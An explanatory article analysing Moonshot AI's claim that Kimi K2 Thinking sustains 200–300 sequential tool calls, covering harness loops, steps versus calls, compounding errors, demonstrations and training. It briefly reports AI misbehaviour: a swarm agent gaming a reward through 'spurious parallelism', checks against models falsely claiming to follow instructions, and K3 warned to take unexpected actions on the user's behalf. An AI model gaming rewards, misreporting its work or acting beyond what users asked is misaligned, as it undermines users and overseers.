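# Kimi K2 Thinking's claim of 200 to 300 sequential tool calls

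## What is Kimi K2 Thinking, and what is a tool call?

Kimi K2 Thinking is a large language model that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released on 6 November 2025 for anyone to download. It is a "thinking" or reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it answers. Moonshot built it to use tools while it works, which let it search the web, open pages and run code. The company said in its launch post, *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, that the model could make up to 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without a person stepping in. The significance of that number depends on what counts as a call and on the software that runs around the model.

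### The model and its family

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot in March 2023. That October, the company launched Kimi, a chatbot that could take in up to 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation.

Kimi K2 followed in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which uses only 32 billion of them to produce each token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which such models read and write. The model uses only some of its parameters because it is a "mixture of experts". Much of its network consists of 384 separate blocks, and for each token it uses eight of them, plus one that is always active.

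K2's developers chose its number of attention heads with long runs of tool use in mind. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it, takes more computation as the text grows, and heads are the parallel units that do this work. K2 has 64 heads, half as many as DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model whose design it largely follows. *Kimi K2* reports that using 128 heads would add 83% to the computation needed at a length of 128,000 tokens, while smaller experiments found that text prediction improved by 0.5 to 1.2%. The team judged that the improvement did not justify the extra computation for a model that would spend its time working through long records of its own actions.

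The July model was "non-thinking", meaning that it answered or called a tool without first writing out a long deliberation. An update in September, K2 0905, kept the model the same size and raised its context window from 128,000 tokens to 256,000, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*. The context window is the most text that the model can take into account at once. When a model works with tools, the question, the tool descriptions, the model's reasoning, its requests and whatever the tools send back all count toward this limit.

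K2 Thinking has the same size and context window as K2 0905. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, shares its title with the July report but describes the November model, and the architecture it lists matches the September card line for line. So if K2 Thinking handles longer tasks than K2 0905 did, the reason must be further training and the extra text it writes while working.

The July model's training already included a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the model uses tools, an attempt can be a series of actions with one score at the end. Moonshot describes K2 Thinking as "end-to-end trained" to mix reasoning with tool calls.

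Kimi K2 Thinking has as many parameters as its predecessor, K2, but the download is 594 gigabytes rather than 1.03 terabytes, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking* by the software developer Willison (2025). He thought this was because Moonshot now stores the weights (the parameters, in file form) as four-bit integers. Moonshot says this format roughly doubles generation speed. Another developer, Awni Hannun, ran the model on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each, at about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, a run of 300 calls with 500 tokens of writing for each would take almost three hours, not counting the time spent on the tools.

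The licence, Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), adds one condition to the standard open-source MIT text. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Willison therefore calls it "not quite open source", and "open-weight" is the safer term. For the claim about tool calls, the open weights matter more than this condition, because outsiders can run the model in their own software and count the calls.

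### How a tool call works

A language model produces text, so it cannot open a web page or run a program itself. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Other software, called the harness, reads the call and acts on it. Moonshot AI's developer guide, *Use Kimi API for Tool Calls*, explains this at some length.

The model card for K2 Thinking contains a complete harness in a few dozen lines of code. The developer first writes a placeholder weather function, get_weather, which takes a city's name and always returns "Sunny". They then describe the function for the model, giving its name, when to use it, and the one input it requires. The harness sends this description to the model with a question about today's weather in Beijing.

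Then the loop begins. Each reply from the model arrives with a label giving the reason why the text stopped. If the label indicates a tool call, the harness does the following:

1. It adds the reply to the running record of the conversation.
2. It goes through the calls in the reply, looks up the function that each one names, and runs it with the inputs that the model supplied.
3. It adds each result to the record, tagged with the identifier of the call that it answers.
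4. It sends the whole record back to the model and waits for the next reply.

When a reply arrives with any other label, the loop ends and the harness prints the text of that reply as the answer.

The loop in those lines never pauses for a person. The harness executes each call as it arrives, and a developer who wanted a human to approve each one would have to add that step. The phrase "without human intervention", from Google Cloud's product page *Kimi K2 Thinking* (Moonshot's own word is "interference"), therefore covers two separate facts: the model keeps issuing calls when it could stop and answer, and somebody has built a harness that runs every call without asking for approval. Any developer can build such a harness for any model that can format a call. Moonshot printed the same loop, with the same Beijing weather example, on the card for K2 0905, where only the setting for randomness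 differs. A much worse model could also make 300 calls in this loop by repeating one fruitless search, so a high count on its own is weak evidence of ability.

Moonshot AI's *use kimi api to complete tool calls*, a newer edition of the guide, says that the model sometimes adds a sentence about which tools it needs and why. By default, users see only the final reply, but if they are shown that sentence, they can cancel a mistaken call or correct the choice of tool in the next turn.

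The weather loop also has no limit on its number of passes, so it would continue until the model stopped calling tools or an error stopped it, such as the record outgrowing the context window. A second example, in Moonshot AI's *Using Thinking Models*, does have a limit. In it, K2 Thinking compiles a daily news report with a date tool and a web search, and the harness allows ten passes, a limit commented as a guard against infinite loops. If the tenth reply still contains calls, the harness runs them, leaves the loop and prints "Conversation completed!", although the model has not written a report.

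The ten in that example is the step limit, a setting of the harness. A run can finish in fewer passes, such as four, and the limit can cut short a run that would have continued. Moonshot reduced the number of tool-call steps in its website's chat mode to keep the service fast, and warned that chats there might not reproduce its published scores.

### Steps, calls and their order

The news-report harness counts steps, meaning turns of the model, and one step can hold several calls. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), a study of how such systems load the computers that serve them, explains that a single response may issue multiple calls before control returns to the model, and that all their results enter the record within the same step. In an example from Moonshot's guide, the user asks what "context caching" is. The model first issues one search. After receiving the results, it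 asks for two web pages in a single reply, and then it answers. That makes three calls in two steps, and a third step for the answer.

Over a long run, the number of tool calls can be much larger than the number of steps. At three calls per step, 300 calls take only 100 steps, and a harness with a limit of 300 steps could allow 900 calls. Moonshot AI mixes the two units in one sentence of the model card, saying that K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 consecutive "tool invocations" and that earlier models degrade at 30 to 50 "steps". These figures are directly comparable only if the model makes about one call per step.

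The two page requests in Moonshot's example are parallel calls. Neither needs the other's result, so the harness can run both at once. Moonshot notes in the newer guide that Kimi models tend to group independent calls this way. The search had to come first because the model needed its results to know which addresses to open. Sequential calls are more demanding because a call can depend on earlier results, as when call 200 uses the result of call 199 or call 12.

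A crude sum gives a feeling for the difficulty. Suppose that each call has a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the run. Then a run of 200 calls succeeds about 13% of the time, and a run of 300 about 5%. Real runs are more forgiving, because a model can notice a bad result and try something else. But it does have to notice. (The word "sequential" also promises a little less than it seems to. Three hundred searches for unrelated facts, made one after another, would qualify, and no call in such a run would depend on any other.)

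Sequential work is also slow. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a successor model, cites K2 Thinking as a system that can take hundreds of reasoning steps, with a running time that grows in proportion to the number of steps. To shorten it, K2.5 lets a main agent give parts of a task to sub-agents that work in parallel. The report measures the length of such a run in "critical steps", which are the main agent's steps at each stage plus those of whichever sub-agent takes longest. If the main agent uses one step to start ten sub-agents and each takes 20 steps, the run has 201 steps in total but only 21 critical steps. The claim for K2 Thinking is about a single sequence of steps, so every step would count as critical.

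### Thinking between the calls

K2 Thinking writes some reasoning, makes a call, reads the result, and reasons again before the next call, instead of planning everything first. This pattern is called interleaved thinking. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from ReAct, a prompting method that alternates written reasoning with actions so that new information can determine the next step.

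An invented example shows what this buys. A user asks how old the designer of a certain bridge was when it opened.

- **Step 1.** The model reasons that it needs the designer's name and the opening date, and searches for the bridge. The result gives 1931 as the year of opening and names two engineers, without distinguishing their roles.
- **Step 2.** One of the two may only have supervised the building work, so the model opens a biography of each, in parallel. The pages credit the design to Marta Lind, born in May 1889. One of them also mentions that floods delayed the opening.
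- **Step 3.** The date from the first step is now in doubt. The model searches newspaper archives for the ceremony and finds a report from September 1932.
- **Step 4.** It subtracts and answers: 43.

A model that had fixed its plan at the start would not have searched for the ceremony. It would have taken 1931 from the first result and answered 42.

The third step makes sense only if the doubt raised after the second is still in the record. For this reason Moonshot tells developers, in *Using Thinking Models*, to send all of the model's earlier reasoning back with every request. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, tested the effect on its own model by removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the record before each new request and comparing the results with those from the full record. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning improved scores across the company's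 benchmarks for tool-using models, with particularly large differences on deep search and software engineering, where tasks run long. These results don't establish how large the effect is for K2 Thinking.

However, the reasoning takes up space in the context window, and developers pay for it by the token. Over hundreds of steps, the record can exceed 256,000 tokens, and Moonshot's test harness then hides the earlier tool outputs from the model.

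Moonshot AI accepts these drawbacks deliberately. After training, a developer can still get better results from the same model by using more computation on each task, either for longer reasoning or for more calls. Researchers call this test-time scaling, and Moonshot AI presents K2 Thinking as its latest effort at it, "scaling both thinking tokens and tool calling steps". A run of 300 calls is worth the extra computation if the model solves tasks late in the run that it would have failed had the harness stopped it at call 50.

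## What did Moonshot claim, and what did its demonstrations show?

Moonshot mostly describes how many tool calls K2 Thinking can make, and only partly what calls late in a sequence achieve. Its claims also vary in strength, sometimes within a single page.

### The wording

Moonshot AI wrote near the top of its launch post that the model "can execute up to 200 – 300 sequential tool calls without human interference". The company's tweet that day, reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking with 44.9 acheivement on HLE* (2025), also included "up to". In the launch post's later passage on web search, Moonshot left out "up to" and wrote that the model "can execute 200–300 sequential tool calls".

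With "up to", one run of 200 calls is enough to make the sentence true. Without it, most readers will take 200 to 300 calls to be something the model does routinely. ("Up to" is odd in front of a range anyway, since a maximum is a single number. Moonshot may have meant that its longest runs ended somewhere between 200 and 300 calls, or that quality holds until somewhere in that stretch.)

In the model card, Moonshot also made claims about quality, describing workflows "that last hundreds of steps without drift". Drift is the gradual loss of the original task. For example, a model that should be comparing three suppliers' prices might, eighty calls later, be collecting the history of one of them. Moonshot also claimed that the model's behaviour stays "coherent" and directed at its goal for up to 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, whereas "prior models" start to "degrade" after 30 to 50 steps.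 In the card's opening paragraph, it attributed the benchmark records to deeper reasoning and to "stable tool-use across 200–300 sequential calls", again without "up to".

Some companies that offer the model kept the qualifier "up to". Vercel, which hosts web applications, used Moonshot's sentence word for word, and Google Cloud also kept the qualifier. In *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, the education company DeepLearning.AI wrote "up to 300 calls", which keeps the upper limit but drops the lower figure.

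Other outlets left out the qualifier, but Moonshot had itself published the claim both with and without it. The news site The Decoder, in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*, put the number at "between 200 and 300". The newsletter Turing Post, the cloud provider Lambda and the trade site Techstrong, in *Moonshot AI's K2 Thinking model takes a different approach to problem solving*, all wrote 200 to 300. TestingCatalog wrote that the model "sustains" that many calls, and NVIDIA copied the "stable tool-use" line into its catalogue.

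### Four claims in one

These sentences contain four separate claims:

- Length: K2 Thinking makes runs of 200 to 300 sequential calls.
- Focus: it keeps to the user's goal throughout such a run.
- Benefit: the later calls raise the chance of success.
- Novelty: earlier models could not do this.

The length claim is the easiest to test because the harness handles every call and can count them. One log with more than 200 calls would prove that such runs occur. To show how often they occur, Moonshot would have to publish the number of calls in the median run, in the longest tenth of runs, and in the longest run. Moonshot's harness set a limit of 300 steps on its search benchmarks, but that limit doesn't show how many calls the runs made.

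Testing focus requires someone to read the runs. Graders could take a sample of long runs and judge, at every twentieth call, whether the model is still working on the original question. Software could count some signs of drift, such as repeated searches, malformed calls, and return visits to unhelpful pages, and plot their frequency against position in the run. A tester could also give the model an instruction at the start, such as to use only sources published after 2015, and check whether it still follows it at call 250.

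Testing the benefit claim requires plotting the solve rate by step, which is the share of tasks solved within a given number of steps. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks in a harness with a limit of 300 steps. By step 50 it has finished 60 tasks, 50 of them correctly. It keeps working on the other 40 and solves seven more by step 150 and another three by step 300. The solve rate is then 50% at step 50, 57% at step 150 and 60% at step 300, so the second half of the allowance adds three solved tasks.

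In this invented case, 83% of the short runs ended in a right answer, but only 25% of the long ones did. The long runs are long because their tasks are hard, so their lower success rate doesn't show that the extra steps did harm. Without those steps, the total number of right answers would have stayed at 50.

The curve can also overstate the value of late steps. It never falls, and it attributes to those steps any answer that the model could already have guessed at step 50. In a stricter test, the harness would copy each run at steps 50, 100 and 200 and require an immediate answer from each copy. If the forced answers at step 200 are right no more often than those at step 50, the 150 steps in between were wasted.

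To check whether the ability is new, a tester would give older models the same tasks, tools and limit, and compare where each model's curve flattens. If K2 0905's curve stopped rising around step 40 while K2 Thinking's kept rising past step 200, that would be evidence that the ability is new. Final scores aren't enough to show this, because an older model may have failed at step 5 by misreading the question.

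### Why length is hard

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how errors compound. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, and the model can't repair an error, it gets through *t* steps with probability *p* to the power *t*.

| Reliability per step | 23 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 63% | 36% | 0.2% |
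| 99% | 79% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 74% |

At 99% reliability, then, a model would usually complete a run of 23 steps and almost never one of 300.

The formula also gives the longest run that a model can complete with probability *s*, which is about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. A model needs 98.6% accuracy per step for even odds of completing 50 steps, and 99.77% for even odds of completing 300. So a run six times as long requires an error rate about six times lower, but that improvement would add little more than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that, in general, small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. This makes Moonshot's claim easier to believe, because a jump from 50 steps to 300 does not require a new kind of ability.

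Both simplifying assumptions are wrong for a model that searches the web, though, and they are wrong in opposite directions.

A model can often repair its errors. If it errs on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error. Its chance of completing 300 steps without an unrepaired error is then 74%, compared with 5% if it repaired none. But repairs also take steps, so a count of 300 calls can mean that the task needed many steps or that the model spent much of the run fixing its own mistakes.

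Reliability also changes as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. The best performer in this test was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, but even it made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

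The accuracy of individual turns was falling, too, and the researchers tested whether the cause was the growing length of the record or the mistakes in it. They rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model tends to continue the pattern in its context, and the pattern now includes mistakes. The July version of Kimi K2, one of the models tested, was still nearly perfect at turn 100 when its record was free of errors, but got worse as the researchers added them.

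At least in the Qwen3 models, switching on written reasoning removed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The record also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the models think about each turn almost afresh.

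It is uncertain how much of this applies to K2 Thinking. The model reasons before each call, and reinforcement learning was already part of K2's training. But Moonshot tells developers to keep all earlier reasoning in the record. If leaving it out protected the Qwen3 models, K2 Thinking lacks that protection. Adding small numbers is also much tidier than reading web pages, and the researchers call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

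### Where does "30–50 steps" come from?

Moonshot compares K2 Thinking with earlier models in half a sentence of the model card, without naming any model, task or test or defining "degrade". The comparison does not appear in the launch post.

Others repeated the claim about earlier models or gave a variant of it. A page from United Nations University likens those models to "brilliant-but-flaky interns" that lose the thread or fail entirely after 30 to 50 steps, and presents this as established fact. Lambda wrote that previous models needed a person to step in every 20 to 30 steps. That is a different figure for a different event, and it also has no test behind it.

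digifella's *Kiki K2* (2026), a set of personal notes and so a weak source, describes Kimi-Researcher, a research agent that Moonshot built before K2 Thinking. By discarding documents it no longer needed, Kimi-Researcher could continue a single run for more than 50 iterations, compared with 10 for simpler agents. If the notes are right, Moonshot already had a system that could run past the point where "prior models" supposedly fail, though digifella doesn't say how well it worked by then.

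The look-up task gives firmer evidence, some of it in Moonshot's favour. A non-thinking model whose mistakes pile up in its record could well go wrong within a few dozen steps, but thinking models do much better. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many look-ups and additions a model could do in a row in one reply and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, xAI's Grok 4 384 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four without written reasoning, while its thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100.

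All of these models came before K2 Thinking. Their long chains involved no tools or unexpected results from the outside world, so they don't refute the model card. But they cast doubt on its claim that "prior models" as a group broke down after 30 to 50 steps. That claim is plausible for K2 Thinking's non-thinking predecessors but unsupported for the rival thinking models that Moonshot lists beside it in the card's score tables.

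### The launch demonstrations

Moonshot illustrated the launch with a mathematics problem, several programs and a research question. In the launch text, it gave a count of calls only for the mathematics problem, which the model solved through "23 interleaved reasoning and tool calls".

Moonshot AI calls the problem PhD-level, and *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* identifies it as an advanced probability problem. In this example of interleaved thinking, according to The Decoder, the model searched for relevant literature on its own, ran calculations and found the correct answer.

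The 23-step demonstration is weak evidence that the model can make 200 to 300 sequential tool calls. Twenty-three is about a ninth of 200, and it is below the 30 to 50 steps at which Moonshot says earlier models start to fail. If the company counted stretches of reasoning and tool calls together, only about half of the 23 were tool calls. Moonshot also picked this single success and did not say how many attempts it took.

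K2 Thinking built the example programs "from a single prompt". The best known is a browser-based document editor in the style of Microsoft Word, with a toolbar, a ruler, font formatting, lists and tables. The Decoder found it impressive if accurate, but noted that Moonshot had not shared the prompt. The model's page on Product Hunt, a site for presenting new products, also mentions voxel art, scenery made of small cubes.

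"From a single prompt" means that the user wrote one message and then left the model alone. It doesn't indicate how many tool calls the model made. A model could produce the same editor by writing the whole web page in one reply without using a tool, or by writing a draft, running it, reading the error messages and revising it a hundred times.

In the research demonstration, the model had to identify a person from a description that covered a college degree, a career in the National Football League and roles in films and television. The Decoder reports that the model worked through several sources and arrived at the former player Jimmy Gary Jr. Neither The Decoder's account nor Moonshot's description of the example gives the number of tool calls, though a task like this could plausibly take hundreds. For example, if forty former players fit the first clues and the model needed three calls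 to check each one's acting credits, it would make 120 calls before any dead ends. Most of those calls would not depend on one another, so a mistake about one player would not affect the check on the next.

Visitors to kimi.com could not easily check the claim at launch either, because the chat mode there allowed fewer steps and offered only some of the tools. Moonshot AI promised that the full agentic mode would come "soon". If a chat stopped after a dozen calls, it may have been because of the website's settings.

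A proper test required the tester's own harness and either Moonshot's paid developer interface or the downloaded weights. Through the paid interface, a run would have cost about five dollars. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* lists a price of $2.50 per million tokens that the model writes and $0.15 per million tokens of cached input, which is text the service has already processed for an earlier request. At 500 written tokens per step, 300 steps come to 150,000 tokens, or about 38 cents. If the record that the model rereads at each step averages 100,000 tokens, 300 requests add up to 30 million tokens, or $4.50 if all of it is cached. An outside group could therefore have published call counts for a hundred tasks for about $500, and Moonshot could have done so for less.

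### Call counts in later announcements

Moonshot's next releases came with larger numbers, but the numbers did not always measure the same thing.

Willison wrote about Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. In its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot described Agent Swarm, a system of up to 100 parallel sub-agents working "across up to 1,500 tool calls". Later in the post, Moonshot called the 1,500 "coordinated steps". The total is five times the upper figure of 300 for K2 Thinking, but divided evenly among 100 sub-agents it is 15 calls each, fewer than the 23 in the mathematics demonstration. When Moonshot tested the swarm on BrowseComp, it allowed the main agent 15 steps and each sub-agent 100. Moonshot advertised speed as the benefit, with running times up to 4.5 times shorter than for a single agent.

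The swarm's training also shows how the number of sub-agents can go up without more work getting done. At first the main agent tended to do everything itself, one step at a time, so Moonshot gave it a reward for starting sub-agents. The agent could earn that reward by starting many of them without dividing the task sensibly, which *Kimi K2.5* calls "spurious parallelism". To counter this, Moonshot added a reward for subtasks that the sub-agents completed, then reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training, until only the result of the whole task counted. Similarly, a longer sequence of tool calls may not mean that more work got done.

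For K2.6, also released in 2026, Moonshot reported tool-call counts for single coding sessions. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes one in which the model installed a small language model on a Mac and wrote software in Zig, a little-used programming language, to run it. It made more than 4,000 tool calls in over 12 hours and, through 14 rounds of improvement, raised the small model's speed from about 15 tokens a second to about 193. In another session, the model made more than 1,000 calls over 13 hours while working on exchange-core, an open-source program that matches buyers and sellers on a financial exchange, and nearly tripled one measure of its throughput.

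Moonshot chose these cases too, but they are better evidence than anything in the K2 Thinking launch because they come with counts and the model was working on a quantity it could measure after every attempt. A plot of speed against the number of calls would serve the same purpose as a solve rate by step, because it would show whether call 3,500 still helped. Moonshot also uses the figure 4,000 differently in the same post, for the total steps that the K2.6 swarm can take across 300 sub-agents, or about 13 each.

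Moonshot also began to measure runs by how long they lasted. Its engineers left an agent based on K2.6 to handle monitoring and incident response for five days. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* describes how the K2 family progressed from multi-step tool use to coding sessions of several hours and then to projects of several days, with a longer gap between human check-ins each time.

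Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, continues in this way. Its most striking example is a 48-hour autonomous run in which the model designed and verified a small computer chip, but Moonshot doesn't say how many calls the run took. For another example, a website on the history of specialised AI chips, Moonshot reports more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches and more than 1,100 data requests from a terminal, over 120 rounds of revision. It doesn't say whether one agent made all of these in a single sequence.

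Moonshot AI also warns in the K3 post that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it runs into a small problem or an ambiguous request, because its training heavily emphasized long and difficult tasks. Such a model can run for two days without human intervention and still do something the user did not ask for.

K3.1 Pro reached developers on 23 October 2026, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). In one internal test, the model built a simulator of human walking and improved its controller until the simulated figure, which at first collapsed within seconds, could walk for 11.2 seconds. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that this took 167 "missions" and 420 independent reviews. A mission can contain any number of tool calls, so the mission count can't be compared with the 200 to 300 calls claimed in November 2025.

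## What did Moonshot disclose about the training?

Moonshot disclosed very little about how it trained K2 Thinking. In the model card, it describes the model as "end-to-end trained to interleave chain-of-thought reasoning with function calls". In the launch post, it adds only that it scaled up both thinking tokens and tool-calling steps. It did not publish the reward, the training tasks, the length of the training runs or any ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of the training to see what it contributed.

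The most serious omission for the claim of 200 to 300 calls is the length of the training runs. If the model was trained on runs of 300 steps, it had a chance to learn from mistakes that only appear late, but if those runs stopped at 60, its behaviour beyond that point is extrapolation. An ablation would also have helped separate the effect of K2 Thinking's further training from the effect of the reasoning it writes while working.

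Moonshot wrote technical reports for K2 and K2.5, but in February 2026 *Kimi K2.5* cited the launch post for K2 Thinking rather than a technical report. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* lists "specific training methods and datasets" as undisclosed.

### The question session on Reddit

On 10 and 11 November 2025, Moonshot's founders and researchers answered questions on Reddit. Two of the answers in Moonshot AI's *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap* concern the training. When a user asked about speed, the team replied that "the way we trained K2 Thinking favors relatively more thinking tokens". Another user asked what had been most challenging, and the team said that alternating between thinking and tool calls "takes a lot of work to get right", but did not describe the work.

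Later measurements show the preference for more tokens. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, K2 Thinking averaged about 30,000 tokens per problem, compared with 16,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 15,000 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Kimi K2.5*. All three models scored between 93% and 95%.

The rest of the method is a matter of inference from Moonshot's other publications. The best of these are the July 2025 report on K2, a June 2025 post on the research agent Kimi-Researcher, and the K2.5 report. Moonshot says that it built K2 Thinking "starting with Kimi K2", so much of K2's training probably carried over. (The phrase is ambiguous, though. It could mean the finished K2 or the base model, which had not yet learned to use tools.)

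### Practice runs with invented tools

Examples of long tool use are rare in ordinary text, so Bai and colleagues generated them. They collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and used language models to invent over 20,000 more, starting from broad fields such as financial trading or robot control and working down to particular applications. They then created thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and set of tools, and generated tasks for each agent. Each task had a rubric listing the criteria for success, the expected pattern of tool use, and checkpoints.

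The pipeline turned a task into a run by simulating a user and tools. A language model played the user, with a personality and a style of speaking. A simulator answered the tool calls, keeping track of what earlier calls had changed and sometimes returning a failure or an odd result. A language model then judged each run against the rubric, and the team kept only the runs that passed.

In an invented example, the agent has a calendar and a tool for booking meeting rooms. The simulated user asks for a room on Tuesday, then halfway through changes it to Wednesday. The simulator reports that the first room is taken. The rubric requires the agent to check the calendar before booking and to end with one booking, on Wednesday. A run that leaves the Tuesday booking in place fails and is left out of K2's training data.

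The team trained K2 to imitate the remaining runs, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. For programming tasks, they ran actual code in isolated environments and checked it with tests, because simulated results are a poor substitute for real ones. The pipeline could produce tens of thousands of examples.

This stage plausibly taught K2 to format calls, react to errors and keep track of a changing situation, all of which a 300-call run requires. But Bai and colleagues don't say how long the synthetic runs were. They may well have been short, because it would be hard to keep a simulated world consistent over hundreds of calls.

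### Reinforcement learning in K2

After the imitation stage, Moonshot used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automatic software checks where possible. Mathematics problems and logic puzzles had known answers, and programs had to pass tests. For software engineering, Bai and colleagues collected real problem reports and code changes from GitHub, and built a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated environments at once.

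Moonshot also took precautions against the model earning rewards without doing the work. One check looked for false claims of having followed an instruction. A separate judge model checked answers sentence by sentence for factual claims that the context did not support. This second check is particularly relevant for an agent that has read forty web pages, since it penalizes claims that appear in none of them.

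Creative writing and open-ended questions have no answer to check, so K2 graded its own responses to them. It compared the responses in pairs using a set of rubrics, and the resulting ranking determined the reward. Self-grading could become too lenient or idiosyncratic, so the team kept updating the grader with results from tasks that did have checkable answers.

Two of the rubrics forbid compliments to the user at the start of an answer and sentences that explain why the answer is good. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics favour confident answers and may lead the model to overstate its certainty. If K2 Thinking inherited this tendency, it would work against long searches, because a model that is too sure of its first answer is less likely to keep searching.

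All these rewards entered the same training objective, which the team took from K1.5, an earlier Moonshot model:

```
L(θ) = E over x of  (1/K) · Σ [ r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π_θ(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x) ) ]²
```

The training software adjusts the model to make *L* as small as possible. The symbols mean the following:

- *θ* stands for the model's parameters.
- *x* is a task, and E is the average over the tasks in the training set.
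- *y*ᵢ is one of the *K* responses that the model produces for that task, and the sum runs over all of them. For a task with tools, the response is a whole run.
- *r*(*x*, *y*ᵢ) is the reward for that response, and *r̄*(*x*) is the mean reward of all *K*.
- π_old(*y*ᵢ|*x*) is the probability that the model gave to the response before the update, and π_θ(*y*ᵢ|*x*) is the probability that it gives now.
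- *τ* is a positive number that keeps the updates small.

The bracket is zero when the logarithm equals (*r* − *r̄*)/*τ*. So the objective sets a target for each response, which should become more likely if its reward was above the mean and less likely if it was below. Suppose one of four responses to a task is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so with *τ* = 1 the right response should become about 2.1 times as likely as before, and each wrong one about 22% less likely. A larger *τ* shrinks these changes.

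If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Bai and colleagues therefore chose mathematics and logic problems of moderate difficulty, which the model solved sometimes but not always. Likewise, a task that takes 300 steps is useless for training until the model occasionally completes it, so the model probably has to train on tasks of intermediate length first.

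K2's training also discouraged long responses by setting a token budget for each kind of task. The software cut off and penalized any response that exceeded its budget. Moonshot must have loosened these budgets for K2 Thinking, given the team's remark on Reddit and the 30,000 tokens per mathematics problem, but it hasn't published the new ones.

Bai and colleagues did prepare their system for long runs. They write that runs "can be extremely long", without giving a number, and that a few slow ones could delay all the others. So the software pauses an unfinished run and resumes it in the next round of training, when a slightly different version of the model continues it.

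### Kimi-Researcher

Kimi-Researcher is the closest documented precedent for K2 Thinking's long searches. The K2.5 team cites it as its example of "traditional agentic RL", meaning reinforcement learning for a single agent that acts step by step. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent with a search tool, a text-based browser and a tool for running code. At each step the agent writes some reasoning, then either calls a tool or finishes.

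Moonshot calls Kimi-Researcher's training "end-to-end" because a single model learned planning, searching and reading together, from its own complete runs. Many research agents of the time were workflows, in which a developer assigned fixed roles such as planner and searcher to several models and wrote rules for passing work between them. Moonshot preferred learning from the model's own runs to imitating recorded examples, because good examples of long tasks are hard to collect and go out of date when the tools used in them change.

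Moonshot wrote training questions that were impossible or very inefficient to answer without particular tools, and others that required a lot of reasoning. An automated system generated question-and-answer pairs and removed those that were ambiguous, trivial or wrong. The main algorithm was REINFORCE, a standard method that makes a model's actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them.

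The reward depended on the outcome. Moonshot then discounted it for correct runs, so that step *i* of a run with *T* steps earned

*r* × *γ*^(*T* − *i*)

where *r* is the outcome reward and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. The last step earns the full reward, and each step before it a little less. If two runs are both correct, the early steps of the shorter one therefore earn more, which encourages the model to find the answer quickly.

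Moonshot AI doesn't give the value of *γ*, which has a large effect on long runs. At *γ* = 0.99, the first step of a correct 23-step run receives 80% of the reward, but the first step of a correct 300-step run receives only 5%. At 0.999, the figures are 98% and 74%. If Moonshot used such a discount for K2 Thinking, it must have been very mild, or the first steps of the longest runs would have received almost no reward.

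Kimi-Researcher averaged 23 reasoning steps per task. The same number appears in K2 Thinking's launch demonstration, presumably by coincidence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Deep Research Overview* also gives averages of 74 search keywords and 206 web addresses per task, so a single step often covered several searches. Moonshot published no maximum, but its post confirms digifella's figure of more than 50 iterations, which were made possible by a mechanism for discarding unneeded documents.

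The post also describes a small ablation in which a model trained with this mechanism used 30% more iterations and, according to Moonshot, performed better because it gathered more information. This is the closest thing to evidence that longer runs help in anything Moonshot published before K2 Thinking. However, Moonshot gives no scores, and the mechanism also removes clutter from the context, which could improve results in runs of any length.

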